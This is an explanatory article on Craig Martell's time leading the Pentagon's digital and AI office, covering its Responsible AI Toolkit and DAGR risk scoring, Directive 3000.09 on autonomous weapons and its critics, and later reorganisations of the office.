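# Craig Martell and the Pentagon's Responsible AI Policy, 2022 to 2024

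## Martell's office and the plan it had to carry out

Craig Martell is a computer scientist who led the US Department of Defense's work on data and artificial intelligence from June 2022 to April 2024. He was the first permanent Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, a post the department had created a few months earlier. The abbreviation CDAO refers to both the officer and the office. In February 2020, the department had adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI. Martell's office was largely responsible for turning them into working procedures, and it released its best-known product, the Responsible AI Toolkit, in November 2023.

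Martell came to the Pentagon from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where he was head of machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. He had run machine intelligence at Dropbox from 2018 to 2020 and, before that, led AI teams at LinkedIn. He already knew the military from teaching at the Naval Postgraduate School, where he was associate chairman of computer science from 2003 to 2014, according to the Department of Defense's biography, *Craig Martell*. He had tenure there and specialised in natural language processing, which deals with human language. The biography lists no earlier job in weapons policy or military procurement.

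The Department of Defense announced Martell's appointment on 25 April 2022 in *DoD Announces Dr. Craig Martell as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense and Martell's future superior, said in the announcement that she hoped his appointment would help the department build and use AI faster. At a symposium on 8 June, the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, said Martell had been in the job for three days, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Digital Transformation, AI Important in Keeping Battlefield Edge, Leaders Say*. Martell's first day was therefore about Monday 6 June.

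Sources differ on when Martell left. DefenseScoop's *Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first-ever Chief Digital and AI Officer, to depart* (March 2024) gave his departure date as 15 April, while Nextgov's *Pentagon names new top official for digital and AI* (2024) had his successor, Radha Plumb, taking over on 8 April. The CDAO's biography of Plumb dates her start to 9 April. Martell probably handed over the title on 8 or 9 April and stayed a few days longer. Either way, he held the post for about 22 months.

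### Four organisations in one

Hicks created the CDAO in a memorandum of 8 December 2021 because she wanted one senior official over several organisations that had developed separately. She named three in December: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the department's AI hub since 2018; the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists; and the Chief Data Officer. In February, in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), she added Advana, a data and analytics platform from the comptroller's office. The new office opened on 1 February 2022 with Sherman as acting chief. It reached what the department calls full operating capability on 1 June, the week before Martell started.

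On paper the job had considerable authority. The CDAO reported directly to Hicks and through her to the secretary of defense. He had the right to access all the department's data, inherited the old AI center's authority to buy technology, and could use special hiring rules. Within his own field he could exercise the secretary's authority, except where a law or executive order limited it. He could also ask other offices to waive their regulations for a digital project, and they had to answer within a set time, though they could refuse.

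Hicks divided responsibilities between the CDAO and other offices in a second memorandum on the same day, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The chief information officer kept networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The under secretary for research and engineering kept AI policy for the stages from basic research to advanced prototypes, and the CDAO took over at operational prototypes and led adoption from there. The under secretary for policy kept the lead on technology policy in most dealings with allies and other government agencies. The CDAO received responsible AI, the department's name for the practices meant to carry out its ethical principles, and policy on AI assurance, which covers the testing and other evidence that a system works as intended. It had to lead on both in collaboration with the research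 office and the department's operational testers.

Hicks wanted a formal charter to define these roles by 1 June 2022, five days before Martell's first day. The charter she eventually approved, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect on 18 November 2024, seven months after he had left. It was the first standing directive to give the CDAO the job of leading policy on how the department applies its ethical principles.

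Officials from the CDAO and the chief information officer's staff told evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about who did what, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) governance and acquisition process. They disagreed, for example, over the meaning of "digital infrastructure", which Hicks had told the CDAO to create while leaving "core infrastructure" with the chief information officer. The evaluators also found more than 60 directives, memoranda and other documents that still named one of the four old organisations as owner. The drafts of the charter and its companion instruction dealt with six of them.

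Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed across the department and on a staff shortage in the administrative office that publishes policy, so it would be unfair to blame Martell for all of it. But because of the delay, he had to rely on memoranda for his authority whenever he asked other offices for something, throughout his tenure.

### The five principles

The secretary of defense adopted the AI Ethical Principles in a memorandum dated 21 February 2020. Each has a one-word name:

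- Responsible: people exercise judgment and care, and people remain answerable for how the department develops, fields and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias in its systems.
- Traceable: the staff involved understand how a system works and how its makers built it, and they can audit its data, methods and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life.
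- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and can disengage or switch off a system that shows it.

These principles are too broad for a software team to work from directly. Merel Ekelhof, a foreign exchange officer on the CDAO's policy staff, tried to clarify their purpose in an essay for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. She wrote that the principles apply existing commitments, including the law of war and the US Constitution, to AI and do not create new law. In her view, engineers, lawyers, buyers, testers and commanders each have to consider the principles in their own part of the work, and an ethics review before purchase, a round of testing or a commander's last check cannot settle whether a system is responsible.

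There is a good argument for this, since the people who choose the training data and the people who use the finished system can make quite different mistakes. The drawback is that there is no single point at which someone must sign off, and no obvious place for an outsider to check whether the department keeps to its principles.

### The Pathway

The plan for distributing the work is the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), or the Pathway. A Responsible AI Working Council, rather than Martell, prepared it under Hicks's memorandum of 26 May 2021, which had recommitted the department to the principles. A label in the published file gives a revision date of 3 June 2022, the Friday before Martell started. Another dates Hicks's signature to 15 June, when Martell had been in office for nine days. The department released the plan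 a week later.

The inspector general's report credits the CDAO with issuing the Pathway, which is imprecise because Hicks signed it, but the office's staff did help produce it. Diane Staheli, the CDAO's chief of Responsible AI, arrived a few weeks before Martell and "spearheaded this important document to publication", according to *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, an interview by the CDAO's press staff. She also led the work of carrying it out. Jane Pinelis, the chief of AI assurance, ranked above her and was to give executive-level guidance, as the trade publication FCW reported in *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'*. Martell therefore answered for the Pathway's progress in his office, while two layers of specialists did the daily work.

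The Pathway has six parts, which the department calls tenets. Ekelhof's essay gives the aim of each ("warfighter" is the department's word for a member of the armed forces):

| Tenet | Aim |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI governance | Continuous oversight of how the department uses AI |
| Warfighter trust | Operators who know the technology well enough to have justified confidence in it |
| AI product and acquisition lifecycle | Attention to risk from the start of a project, without losing the pace the department needs |
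| Requirements validation | AI that fits an operational need, with its risks considered when the department sets requirements |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | A shared understanding with partners at home and abroad |
| AI workforce | Staff who understand the technology as well as their own role demands |

The tenets are divided into 64 numbered tasks, called lines of effort, each assigned to an office. The CDAO coordinates the work, but the army, navy, air force and other parts of the department carry out much of it in their own programmes. Each has a Responsible AI lead, and FCW described two of the leads' reporting duties. Within six months of the plan's approval, they had to tell the CDAO about any significant barriers to meeting the requirements, such as missing hardware or software. Within a year, they had to submit exemplary uses of AI, best practices, ways systems had failed and ways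 to reduce the risk.

Five of the tasks relate directly to what happened under Martell. Line of effort 1.4.2, under governance, called for an update of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Line of effort 2.1.2, under warfighter trust, called for a toolkit for testing AI. The other three were under the product and acquisition lifecycle. Line 3.1.1 called for a toolkit for the people who buy AI, 3.2.1 for a toolkit for the teams that build and manage AI products, and 3.2.2 for guidance on using it. The weapons directive belongs to the policy office, so Martell could at most contribute to its update, but his own staff could make the toolkits.

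FCW reported that each tenet also came with goals and estimated timelines. Meeting them depended partly on offices that did not report to the CDAO.

### What Martell told Congress

Martell first described this work to Congress in March 2023, nine months into the job. In his *Statement for the Record* (2023) for a House Armed Services subcommittee, he wrote that the CDAO was leading or taking part in "over 40 of the 64 lines of effort". He did not say how much of the plan the department had finished. He named trust as the goal of Responsible AI, reasoning that if commanders and troops trust AI systems, the department can modernise with them, and like-minded countries will find it easier to work with the United States.

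Martell gave a fuller account on 14 September 2023 to a House Oversight subcommittee examining how federal agencies use AI. *Statement of Dr. Craig Martell, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (Martell, 2023) began with his office's five strategic initiatives: better data, business performance metrics, shared tools for building AI, a data layer for joint command and control, and digital talent. Responsible AI was not one of the five, but it had its own section later. There he traced the five principles to the Constitution and the law of war, and the Pathway to the principles. He called the Pathway a "comprehensive, coordinated, and structured approach" and listed its six tenets and 64 lines of effort. He wrote that the United States would lead in AI "thanks to our democratic principles, not in spite of them".

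More concretely, Martell said in the statement that the department was setting up processes for a human fail-safe, both during a system's development and after its deployment. Service members would get the skills and tools to report changes in performance or unpredicted behaviour, and to disengage a system. On bias, he described checks of data for errors and for class imbalance, where a data set has far fewer examples of some categories than of others. He mostly described these as processes under way, and again did not report how many of the Pathway's tasks were complete.

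By his last appearance, in March 2024, Martell had a product to present, the Toolkit, which is a voluntary process for project teams. His *Statement for the Record* (2024) listed it among the year's successes under the heading "Delivering Business Wins", together with performance dashboards and faster contracting. This fits the way he talked about Responsible AI throughout, as something that helps the department adopt AI, and the terms on which Hicks had hired him.

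### What auditors checked

There seems to be no public count of how many of the 64 tasks the department finished under Martell or has finished since. The inspector general's evaluation, the closest thing to an audit of his office's policy work, covers the Pathway only as background. Its main findings concern the missing charter and a separate plan for carrying out the department's November 2023 strategy on adopting data, analytics and AI. The evaluators found that this plan was still a draft as of June 2024. The CDAO disputed the criticism and replied that it was already following written guidance to which Martell had agreed. The inspector general closed its recommendation about the plan after receiving the final version.

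The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the department's AI strategies in 2022 and later marked a recommendation as implemented based on the contents of the 2023 strategy. Its review of the AI workforce is more relevant to the Pathway, whose sixth tenet covers training that workforce. GAO found that the department had not yet fully defined or identified its AI workforce, and recommended that the CDAO assign someone to complete the remaining steps. The department partially concurred, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

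## How the Responsible AI Toolkit works

The Toolkit is a long questionnaire with a library of tools attached. A project team answers questions about its AI system at every stage from first idea to retirement, writes down what might go wrong, and follows links to software and templates that may help. The CDAO made it to meet the Pathway's tasks on toolkits. It existed as an internal document in September 2023, and the public web version followed on 14 November. According to its announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), the office hoped publication would make its approach to responsible AI more transparent. The announcement quotes Hicks but not Martell.

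Matthew Johnson, not Martell, was the toolkit's chief architect. Johnson was acting chief of Responsible AI by February 2024, when he and a naval officer explained the toolkit in a slide presentation, Johnson and Hanna's *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024). The CDAO's Responsible AI division worked on it with the Responsible AI Working Council and experts from universities, industry and government, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023).

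Much of the toolkit's material already existed. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* credits guidelines and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. It also credits the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in early 2023, and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns during system design.

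Johnson's team had to connect these to the AI Ethical Principles. They read each principle closely, listed the kinds of tool a project would need to satisfy it, and searched the market for them. For example, part of the governable principle is detecting unintended consequences. The CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the web version's background guide, matches this part to software that estimates whether a system is competent to judge a given case. Where the team found no suitable tool, it had a gap to fill later.

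### One project, six steps

The toolkit centres on SHIELD, a six-step assessment named after the initials of its steps. As an invented example, suppose an air force team wants software that predicts which aircraft parts are about to fail, so that mechanics can replace them in time. The questions the team would face come from the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* and the matching pages of the web version.

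The first step is to set foundations. The team looks for lessons from similar projects, decides which laws and policies apply, and records its reasons. It names the senior people who are accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks. It also describes where a prediction enters the maintenance routine, including whether the software only advises a mechanic or can ground an aircraft without anyone's approval. If the software will exchange data with other AI systems, the team has to document that, because the risk scores depend on it.

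In the second step, "hone operationalizations", the team turns general aims into things it can measure and writes its statements of concern. The CDAO recommends keeping each statement to a sentence or two, with an estimate of impact and likelihood. One for this project might read: "The model will miss failures on the newest aircraft, because few of its training records come from them. Impact: extreme. Likelihood: likely." The team then gives the statement a priority, proposes ways to reduce the risk and chooses a measure of progress for each.

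The data questions in this step could lead the team to change the statement or add new ones. The team examines how people collected and labelled the maintenance records, whether some aircraft are underrepresented and whether the records are out of date. It also decides whether a missed failure, which could bring down an aircraft, is worse than a false alarm, which wastes a part and a mechanic's time. The CDAO also wants teams to consider whether AI achieves something here that a simpler tool could not. A fixed replacement schedule might do nearly as well, which could end the project.

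In the third step, "improve and innovate", the team looks for tools to address its statements of concern. Links beside the questions open entries in a list of about 70 tools. For the newest aircraft, the team could choose out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, or uncertainty quantification, which attaches a measure of confidence to each prediction. It might also keep those aircraft on the old inspection schedule until it has more records. If a company supplies the software, the questions in the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* also cover the contract, including the right to audit the model and who is accountable when it fails.

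Most of the tools that the toolkit links to are open-source products, included as examples of what a team could use. The CDAO does not endorse them, and staff must still get the normal approval before installing one.

Next the team evaluates its progress. It tests the software for robustness, then tests it in working conditions on the hardware that mechanics will use. It trains the mechanics and checks whether the training worked. In the fifth step, "log for traceability", it updates its documentation and sets up a way to report and investigate failures. The CDAO includes a question about whistleblower protection in this step.

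The last step is continuous monitoring, which lasts as long as the system does. The team watches for changes in the data or in how people use the software. The CDAO also lists human "deskilling" as something to monitor. Mechanics, for example, might stop noticing worn parts because they expect the software to find them. The team needs a way to switch the system off or return to an earlier version, and a plan for retiring it. The team also keeps updating the statement about the newest aircraft and tells other projects about near misses.

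No one person has to answer everything. Johnson and Hanna list 19 roles, from mission commander to data steward, and the Toolkit labels each question with the part each role plays:

| Label | Part in the task | Possible holder for the question about training records |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Does the work | Data scientist |
| Accountable | Gives final approval | Program manager |
| Supporting | Helps with the work | Data steward |
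| Consulted | Gives advice before a decision | Mechanics |
| Informed | Hears about progress and decisions | Mission commander |

The names in the right-hand column are examples for the invented project. Users can filter the questionnaire by role, so the data scientist can skip the questions on contracts. In a very small team, one person may hold most of the roles, which largely removes the separation between doing the work and approving it.

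Some questions are labeled "gate". The CDAO recommends settling these before the project moves to its next stage, and a filter shows only these questions. But the project's team usually has to define what counts as passing. Our team would choose its own acceptable rate of missed failures, and could then decide for itself that it had met that rate.

### Scoring the risks

DAGR, the Toolkit's risk guide, provides a way to put numbers on the concerns. The team sorts its risks into six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. It decides in advance what would count as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence. It then places the probability of each risk in one of four bands, which the CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* defines as follows:

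| Band | Probability |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely | About 0–20% |
| Unlikely | About 21–50% |
| Likely | About 51–80% |
| Very likely | About 81–100% |

A grid converts each risk's probability and consequence into a score. A likely risk with an extreme consequence scores 12. The team can accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk, and then scores it again. If the missed failures become very unlikely but their consequence is still extreme, the score falls to 4. Both scores are consistent with a grid that numbers the probability bands and the consequences from one to four and multiplies the two numbers.

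The team adds up the remaining scores in each category. If the software relies on another AI system, it also takes on part of that system's risk. In the CDAO's example, the other system has a social total of 7 and the strength of the dependency is 30%, so the team adds 0.30 × 7 = 2.1 to its own social total. When two systems depend on each other, the team does the calculation in both directions, and the percentages can differ. The guide has no method for estimating the percentage, so the 30% is a judgment and the 2.1 is less exact than it looks.

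Finally, the people in charge decide how much risk they will accept. The CDAO suggests one possible set of limits, in which every risk scores below 6, every category totals below 30, and there is no risk of human or environmental harm. A project that does not meet its limits should go to a higher level for a decision.

This scoring method has some awkward consequences, which are inferred from the arithmetic and not from any trial of DAGR. First, the total depends on how the team lists failures. An extreme failure with a 10% probability scores 4. If the team records it as two separate failures with a 5% probability each, each still counts as very unlikely and scores 4, so the total becomes 8 although the aircraft is no more dangerous.

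Splitting a risk into separate entries can also make a project look safer. Two independent failures, each with an extreme consequence and a 15% probability, score 4 each when listed separately, which is under the limit of 6. But the probability of at least one of them is about 28%, which is in the "unlikely" band. If the grid does multiply likelihood by consequence, a single combined entry would score 8 and fail.

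The bigger weakness is the width of the lowest probability band. An extreme outcome with a probability of one in five gets the same score of 4 as one with a probability of one in a million. Seven such risks total 28 and pass both numerical limits. If each had a 20% probability and they were independent, the chance of at least one extreme outcome would be about 79%.

The suggested ban on any risk of human harm would cover some of these cases. But taken literally, it would also rule out nearly any software that affects aircraft safety, and it does not address an extreme loss of money or secret data. A sensible team would add its own rule for extreme outcomes, which DAGR allows.

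The CDAO presents DAGR as the start of a conversation about risk. The guide's questions are not criteria for a go/no-go decision, and they do not replace the formal approval a system needs before it can operate. The scores are probably useful for ranking risks within one team. Using them to compare projects would be a mistake, but Johnson and Hanna were planning a dashboard to show senior leaders the risk profile "across programs and portfolios".

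### Who has to use it, and who does

The Toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. The CDAO argues that a team that has worked through the questions will have much of the paperwork that lawyers and security officials want to see, and can defend its decisions if someone challenges them later. The CDAO has also worked on a version to support weapon reviews, where consistency with the AI Ethical Principles is compulsory.

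There is a reasonable case for keeping the toolkit voluntary. The department uses AI for everything from office software to targeting, and a compulsory questionnaire long enough to cover all of it would waste time on most projects. Johnson and Hanna also warned that existing assessments can overwhelm a small team. Compulsion might also produce worse answers. *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*, which covers the Defense Innovation Unit's earlier worksheets, reports that companies gave answers too short to show whether a programme complied. It estimates that answering properly takes roughly two to six hours per worksheet at each stage.

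The objection to a voluntary process is that teams with tight deadlines and risky systems most need it but have the strongest reasons to avoid writing their risks down. The gates do not solve this because a team can avoid them by not using the Toolkit. Requiring a short core for high-risk projects and leaving the rest optional would answer much of the objection without burdening every team. The gate filter is already close to such a core, but the CDAO only recommends it.

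Finding out who uses the Toolkit is also hard. According to the CDAO's help page, the public web app stores no answers, and users save their work as a file on their own computers. That protects sensitive projects, but the office cannot see what teams wrote through the app. This may have changed, since the current home page, the CDAO's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit*, recommends creating an account to save projects and work with colleagues.

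The CDAO does not seem to have published a count of completed assessments, or any comparison between projects that used the Toolkit and projects that did not. Johnson and Hanna named such tracking as a priority in February 2024. By then they had developed a version for NATO and were discussing the Toolkit with US intelligence agencies and South Korea. They listed pilots elsewhere in the department as future work, and these were still among the aims for the 2025 and 2026 budget years, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a third-party budget summary. This is good evidence that work on the Toolkit continued, but there is very little evidence here that projects used it.

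### The Toolkit after Martell

Radha Plumb, Martell's successor, released a version of the toolkit for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in December 2024. It has the same structure as the original, with new or modified questions and 33 more tools, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). A screening guide helps teams decide whether generative AI suits their problem before they start work. Like Martell, Plumb argued that trust in AI tools would speed up their adoption.

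The CDAO lost standing on 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Martell had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared that the change would sideline the department's AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, replied that it was helping the office move more quickly. Both could be right, since the office could deliver software faster and still have less influence over the rules for the rest of the department.

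In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised the department's technology offices again, grouping the CDAO with five other bodies under the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael. Breaking Defense reported that Jack Shanahan, a former director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, liked the reasoning but predicted friction. Hegseth's six-page AI strategy, released with the reorganisation, centred on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The CDAO has since defined its mission as enabling an "AI-First" military through those projects.

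On 13 November 2026 the department also renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The department expects existing programmes to continue, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the new name does not mark a technical breakthrough. But the office's redesigned website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Mapes, so it no longer shows whether anyone is chief of Responsible AI. Johnson still held that post in September 2025, when he presented *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025).

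The Toolkit has outlasted at least the first of these changes, though with less mention of ethics. Since becoming the Department of War in September 2025, the department has described it as the Responsible AI Toolkit and, apparently later, as the AI Assurance Toolkit. In the newer description, *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*, the CDAO promises continuous updates and still refers to the AI Ethical Principles, but omits the phrase "ethical considerations", which was in the older one. Johnson had promoted responsible AI as a form of assurance since at least February 2024, so the new name partly continues his approach.

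The questions changed more substantially. In what appears to be a later version, the CDAO refers teams to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's risk manual at points where it earlier recommended DAGR. It also removed questions from the same stage about ethical trade-offs and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes is wrong. New questions cover data privacy and the approval to operate. Teams still have to consider how much human involvement a system needs and how they will check it against the five principles.

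The toolkit appears to be unevenly maintained. The first SHIELD step directs teams to Gamechanger, a search tool for the department's policies. The CDAO scheduled Gamechanger for retirement on 26 June 2026, and its replacement is a search function on the department's generative AI site.

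## The rules on autonomous weapons and the 2023 declaration

The Toolkit is optional, but teams building weapons that pick their own targets must follow Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in 2012. Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It took effect on 25 January 2023, more than seven months after Martell started.

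The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A system that an operator can monitor and override still counts as autonomous. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the targets, and software may track them, time the shot and steer the missile. The person can select a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole category, such as every tank of a certain model. A missile free to attack any tank of that model is therefore autonomous.

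The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons, but not cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. A separate program that helps a headquarters plan strikes would therefore generally fall outside it.

### What the directive asks of people

Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each action before the system takes it. Such a requirement would ban autonomous weapons as the directive defines them.

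A commander can exercise judgment before the weapon is activated by deciding what it may attack, where and for how long. Other parts of the directive support this reading. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Operators need training, an interface that clearly separates their actions from the system's, and a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

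Even Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive incorrectly. In June 2026, one said that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to the news outlet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may be how the military has used its weapons so far, but the directive does not require a human in the loop.

The testing rules require developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt to it, and to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If the weapon uses AI, they also have to confirm that they can reprogram it quickly with new data. After later software changes, they have to check that critical safety features still work. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, and the department explicitly rejects the idea that minimising failure means never firing.

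### Who approves what

Most autonomous weapons also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding, or entry into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

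At the first review, the three officials check seven requirements:

1. The design allows appropriate human judgment.
2. The weapon keeps to the intended time, area and other limits.
3. The design and the plan for using it account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target.
4. Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity reduce the chance and the consequences of failure.
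5. The developers have adequate plans for testing.
6. If the weapon uses AI, there are plans to keep it consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

The second review also has seven requirements, but by then the officials expect results. For example, tests must have shown that operators can exercise judgment with the actual controls and training.

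Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, certain defences for staffed bases and crewed vehicles, similar defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Suppose the army wants a new munition that circles over a battlefield for half an hour and attacks any air-defence radar it recognises. The operator chooses the area and the type of target, but the munition is autonomous because it selects the individual radar. Since it searches for targets, the exemptions for defensive systems don't apply. The army must get approval before formal development and again before fielding. Adding trucks to the munition's targets later would probably be a big enough change to require both reviews again.

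A ship's missile defence system may face several missiles at once, arriving too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. The system selects and engages targets by itself, so it is also autonomous. But it is exempt from senior review because it fires at objects, defends a crewed ship from an urgent attack, and has an operator who can intervene. It still needs ordinary approval, testing and a legal review. It would lose the exemption if the navy used it against people or to hunt for targets far from the ship.

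These exemptions depend on both what a weapon can do and how the military intends to use it. A missile whose software could choose targets alone does not need senior review if the service intends to use it only against targets that an operator has selected. Commanders need approval to use it any other way, but the software does not have to be changed to prevent them from doing so. The boundary is still in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

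### What the CDAO could do

The policy office led the 2023 update under Michael Horowitz, its first director of emerging capabilities policy. He called the result "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), from the department's own news service, also reported that the core was the same. Line of effort 1.4.2 in the Pathway had called for an update, but the department's rules already required it to update or cancel a directive within ten years.

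For Martell's office, the main change was paragraph 1.2.f, which requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the five principles and the Pathway. Consistency with the Pathway thus became one of the conditions for approving a weapon.

Paragraph 2.8 gives the CDAO five duties:

- It monitors and evaluates the AI in these weapons, and their cybersecurity, and advises the secretary of defense.
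- It works with the under secretary for research and engineering to turn the principles and the Pathway into concrete requirements that someone can test.
- It sets policy on how developers define such requirements and demonstrate that an AI system meets them.
- It issues guidance on testing the AI in these weapons.
- It coordinates with the research office and the operational testers on shared testing tools and infrastructure.

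The CDAO has a seat on the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which supports the approvers and can advise a military service on whether a weapon needs senior review, but the CDAO is not an approver itself. The under secretary for policy supervises the group and assigns its chair. The other seats belong to the acquisition and research offices, the general counsel, the operational testers and four parts of the Joint Chiefs' organisation. Martell's representative could object to a weapon, but neither the representative nor Martell could block it. Officials do not discuss individual reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CDAO's advice ever changed one.

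The second and third duties matter most for the sixth requirement. A reviewer can fairly easily check whether a legal review exists, but the phrase "consistent with the AI Ethical Principles" means little until someone decides what evidence would show consistency.

In 2024, Matthew Johnson's team was developing a version of the Toolkit to help with this, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon's autonomous weapon reviews*. The weapon's developers would answer questions as in the public version, and could then combine their answers into a package for the reviewers, covering either the sixth requirement or all seven. Johnson wanted to spare them answering overlapping questions twice. He expected this version to be classified. Its use would be optional, although senior review is compulsory.

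Johnson also saw the project as an experiment. He told DefenseScoop that the directive was the first policy with a review in which developers had to demonstrate consistency with the principles. He hoped to learn whether this requirement, and using the Toolkit to meet it, helped missions succeed, and whether future policies should include something similar. The public may never learn the answer if both the tool and the results are classified.

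If teams can also set their own pass marks, as they mostly do in the public version, three senior officials could receive a thorough package showing that a weapon meets standards its own developers chose. The officials can reject those standards, but they would need technical advice to recognize when the standards were too low. The CDAO's seat on the working group is probably most useful here.

### Waivers, secrecy and the missing ban

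In 2023, Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published a critical review of the directive. They objected that the department can skip senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any official who takes part in the reviews can request a waiver, and the deputy secretary decides. An emergency route is understandable in wartime, though that is also when an untested weapon is most likely to reach the battlefield. One safeguard would be to notify someone outside the department of any waiver. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, reproduces legislative text that would add such a duty to federal law.

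Human Rights Watch also wanted the reviews to be more transparent. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. At a briefing in January 2023, an official would not say whether any weapon had gone through it since. In October 2023, officials were still refusing to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Publishing an annual count of reviews, rejections and waivers would probably not help an enemy, though there are good reasons to keep a weapon's abilities secret.

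The broadest objection is that the directive prohibits nothing outright. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that inherently operate without "meaningful human control" and on all autonomous weapons that target people. Under the directive, the department may develop either kind if the senior officials approve. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, who thought the revision was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers" by showing them how to proceed.

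Human Rights Watch also criticised the undefined word "appropriate" and the removal of several references to "control". A Pentagon official replied that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgment, and that concentrating on judgment was cleaner. Horowitz has since told NOTUS that his team wrote the directive so that it could adapt to new technology.

The two invented cases show why the department prefers a flexible standard, since no single rule about the moment of firing suits both. If a sailor had to approve every shot, the ship's defence might fail when it was most needed. The munition has half an hour to find a radar, so there could well be time to ask an operator. But a flexible standard gives a great deal of power to the people who apply it, and here they work for the department that wants the weapon and do not publish their decisions. This secrecy is a bigger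 weakness than the wording. If the department published even a few anonymised decisions, outsiders could begin to work out what it considers appropriate.

The new definition of "unintended engagement" covers both force against the wrong target and unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Human Rights Watch quoted the definition without the part about collateral damage, which weakens its complaint that the definition leaves out harm to civilians from an attack on the right target. The group did welcome some changes, including the requirement that a weapon keep to a geographic area as well as a time limit.

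### The same ideas in the Political Declaration

Three weeks after reissuing the directive, the United States took a similar approach abroad when it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. The declaration is not legally binding and does not change any country's existing obligations. It covers all military AI, including payroll and recruitment software, so it is much broader than the directive.

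The State Department revised the text after talks with other countries. The February version, reproduced in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), opened by requiring AI in armed conflict to comply with international humanitarian law, also called the law of war. The revised opening adds that all military use of AI must comply with applicable international law. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates the new version to 9 November.

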